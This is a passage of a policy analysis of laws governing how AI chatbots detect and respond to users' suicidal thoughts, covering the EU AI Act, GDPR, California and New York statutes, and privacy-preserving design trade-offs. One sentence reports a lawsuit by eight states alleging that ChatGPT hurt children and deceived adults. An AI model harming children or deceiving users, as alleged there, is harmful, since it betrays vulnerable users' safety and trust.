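The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, this definition covers software that infers emotions from the way a person types, but not software that infers them from written text. The Commission's example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article, but its reasoning, that the content of a text isn't biometric data, should also apply to messages sent to a chatbot.

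A provider could therefore come under these rules without using a camera or microphone. Keystroke rhythm counts as biometric because it is a distinctive way of moving, but the time between two messages probably doesn't, since it reveals little about how someone types.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school product that inferred frustration from pupils' faces, as the webcam detectors in Physics Playground did, would probably break this rule, but one that only counted restarted levels would not. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The Commission cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as the reason for the ban. The ban doesn't cover text, although the same imbalance exists when an employer analyses what staff type to an assistant.

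Elsewhere, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, companies that use it have also had to inform the people concerned. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) explains that they must do so no later than the first exposure, and that the duty also covers analysis done afterwards. The duty would apply to a company that inferred distress from the sound of a user's voice, but not to one that analysed only a transcript of the same call.

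### When an inference becomes health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, including information that reveals someone's mental health. A company can process this data only if the person explicitly consents or one of a few other exceptions applies.

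The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the extra protection for sensitive data applies even if the information is incorrect or the company did not intend to obtain it. A stored flag for suicidal thoughts is therefore probably health data even when it is wrong. A flag showing that a user rejected a spreadsheet formula probably isn't, unless the provider uses months of such flags to infer depression.

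One GDPR exception allows a company to use health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is incapable of consenting. It is therefore a poor basis for scanning everyone's messages. For the contact details that users enter in Trusted Contact, OpenAI relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" in protecting people. That basis wouldn't be enough for a user's own health data, because it isn't one of the GDPR's exceptions.

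The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data but still had to negotiate the final text.

### What California and New York require

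Each state has one law about suicidal users of any age and another about children.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duty concerning distress | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | AI companions | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer to crisis services | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Refer to crisis services, publish the protocol, report yearly | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
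| New York, S. 9051-B | Most chatbots used by minors | Don't use older health information or ask unprompted questions about emotions | January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Companion chatbots used by children | Alert a parent or connect the child to a helpline if danger is imminent | July 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, so it wouldn't cover the automated booking system discussed earlier.

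It is less clear whether the bill covers general-purpose assistants. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the bill's definition doesn't mention marketing, and many people discuss personal matters with ChatGPT.

From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without any information that identifies users. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in another California Legislature analysis, would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular outside audits. Neither figure shows how many people a system missed. A company could double its referrals by lowering its threshold for flagging users, even if most of the extra flags were wrong.

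Anthropic has published a protocol that shows what compliance with SB 243 might look like, although it doesn't name the law. It describes automated detection and lists crisis services, including the US hotline 988. It also warns that Claude may not be suitable for minors, which is similar to another disclosure the law requires. SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anthropic describes its approach as evidence-based but gives no accuracy figures, which the law doesn't explicitly require. The protocol doesn't state how long Anthropic keeps a flag or who can see it.

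A yearly total of Anthropic's banners would be hard to interpret because the banners also appear for fiction about suicide. Anthropic would have to count the fiction cases separately to show how often it referred people who had expressed suicidal thoughts of their own.

New York's Article 47 (New York State Legislature, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but companies don't have to report their referrals. New York's definition of emotional recognition includes text, unlike the EU's.

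A system counts as an AI companion under Article 47 only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks unprompted how a user feels may fall outside the law. The law might start to apply if the provider added such questions to find people in distress.

### New rules for children

On 28 October, New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The bill covers most general-purpose chatbots (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). It also protects adults until the provider has checked their age with an approved method.

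Two of the bans could make it harder to help a child in distress. The chatbot is not allowed to ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or to use information about the user's health or wellbeing from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday and asks about painkillers in a new chat on Tuesday, the chatbot might have to ignore Monday's conversation. The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban applies to a separate safety system.

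A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), restricts chatbots' memory of children's conversations but exempts information needed for the child's safety. If the provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent with a linked account or give the child direct access to a helpline. It may not alert the parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child, and it must tell the child about any alert.

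After such an alert, the provider must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The same duty applies if the provider learns from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. These records could help investigators or parents find out what happened, but they also preserve some of the most private things a child has written.

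### The duty to notice and the right not to be monitored

The case for detecting distress is strongest when nobody else can see it, as happened with Sophie Rottenberg. The software already processes every message to reply, so recognising a crisis adds little intrusion by itself. Governments also increasingly hold providers responsible for harm. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

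Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poem hasn't agreed to a mental-health assessment, and providers haven't shown that their detectors get more people into care. Privacy protections may lag behind the duty to detect. In December 2025, weeks after New York's detection law took effect, the state's governor rejected a health-data privacy bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

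People who know they are being watched may also stop disclosing. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), an animated interviewer asked people personal questions. Those who believed that only software controlled the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was operating it. The possibility of human review might therefore make people less comfortable talking to a chatbot.

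*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997) gives more direct evidence about limits on confidentiality. Ford, Millstein and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to high-school students. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor made no promise. When the promise was unconditional, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions to confidentiality.

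Neither study tested an AI assistant, and the students were responding to an imagined visit. But the reluctant users in the Koko trial showed that some people in crisis do have this fear.

The risk that users will disclose less matters most for alerts to other people. Suppose that 1,000 users at risk would mention suicide to an assistant that only shows a helpline number, and that 10% of them, or 100, would get help as a result. Suppose also that an assistant that may alert a relative would get help for 20% of those who still mention suicide. It would help 140 people if 300 users stopped mentioning it, but only 80 if 600 did. These numbers are invented, but providers could estimate the real ones by comparing what users disclose before and after they learn about alerts.

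For adults, much of this conflict is about what the provider does after detection. A provider could apparently comply with SB 243 and Article 47 by showing the user a helpline, adding one to a running total and deleting the flag.

### Ways to store and share less

Each of these designs protects users at some cost.

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts only | Nobody has an individual flag | Help for the person in danger |
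| Response without a stored label | Reviewers, courts and marketers have no label to use | Memory of earlier crises, and easy auditing |
| Opt-in alerts | Users choose who may learn of their distress | Help from a contact for people who don't enrol |
| Notice to the user | Users can object or explain | Some openness |
| Short retention | Old flags can't resurface | Evidence of slow decline and of past failures |
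| Appeal | Users can correct a wrong label | Some protection for people who deny a real crisis |
| Ban on commercial use | Companies can't exploit distress to sell | Revenue, and some product research if the ban is too broad |

An aggregate count can expose someone in a small group. If a dashboard shows an employer that one person in a team of five mentioned suicide, colleagues may guess who it was. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each count. If each person can change the count by at most one, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, which hardly affects a count of 1,500 but hides a count of 1. This protects users from anyone who sees the count, but the provider's software still has to process their conversations.

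A helpline banner works without a stored record, so the best default is probably to show it without saving the flag that triggered it. But auditors couldn't then compare the classifier's past flags with expert judgements, as they did for the chatbot Ash. A provider could keep flags only for a small sample of users who agreed to take part in research, though volunteers may differ from other users.

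Opt-in alerts miss people who choose not to enrol and people whose accounts don't offer them. OpenAI doesn't offer Trusted Contact in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Business or Edu, so a student in crisis can't rely on it when using a university account. Trusted Contact warns users before human review, so escalation isn't secret, but users whom the detector flagged by mistake also get the warning.

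An appeal should remove a disputed label from the user's record but should not stop future offers of help, because some people who dispute a label, like those in the Koko trial, may still need a crisis service.

A ban on commercial use does not reduce detection accuracy, as long as it still allows the provider to fix its product. SB 1119 prohibits companies from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot and from using what a child says in a chat to target advertising. Companies may show age-appropriate advertisements based on a child's expressed interest in a product, such as running shoes, but may not use that interest to build a profile. SB 1119 gives adults no equivalent protection.
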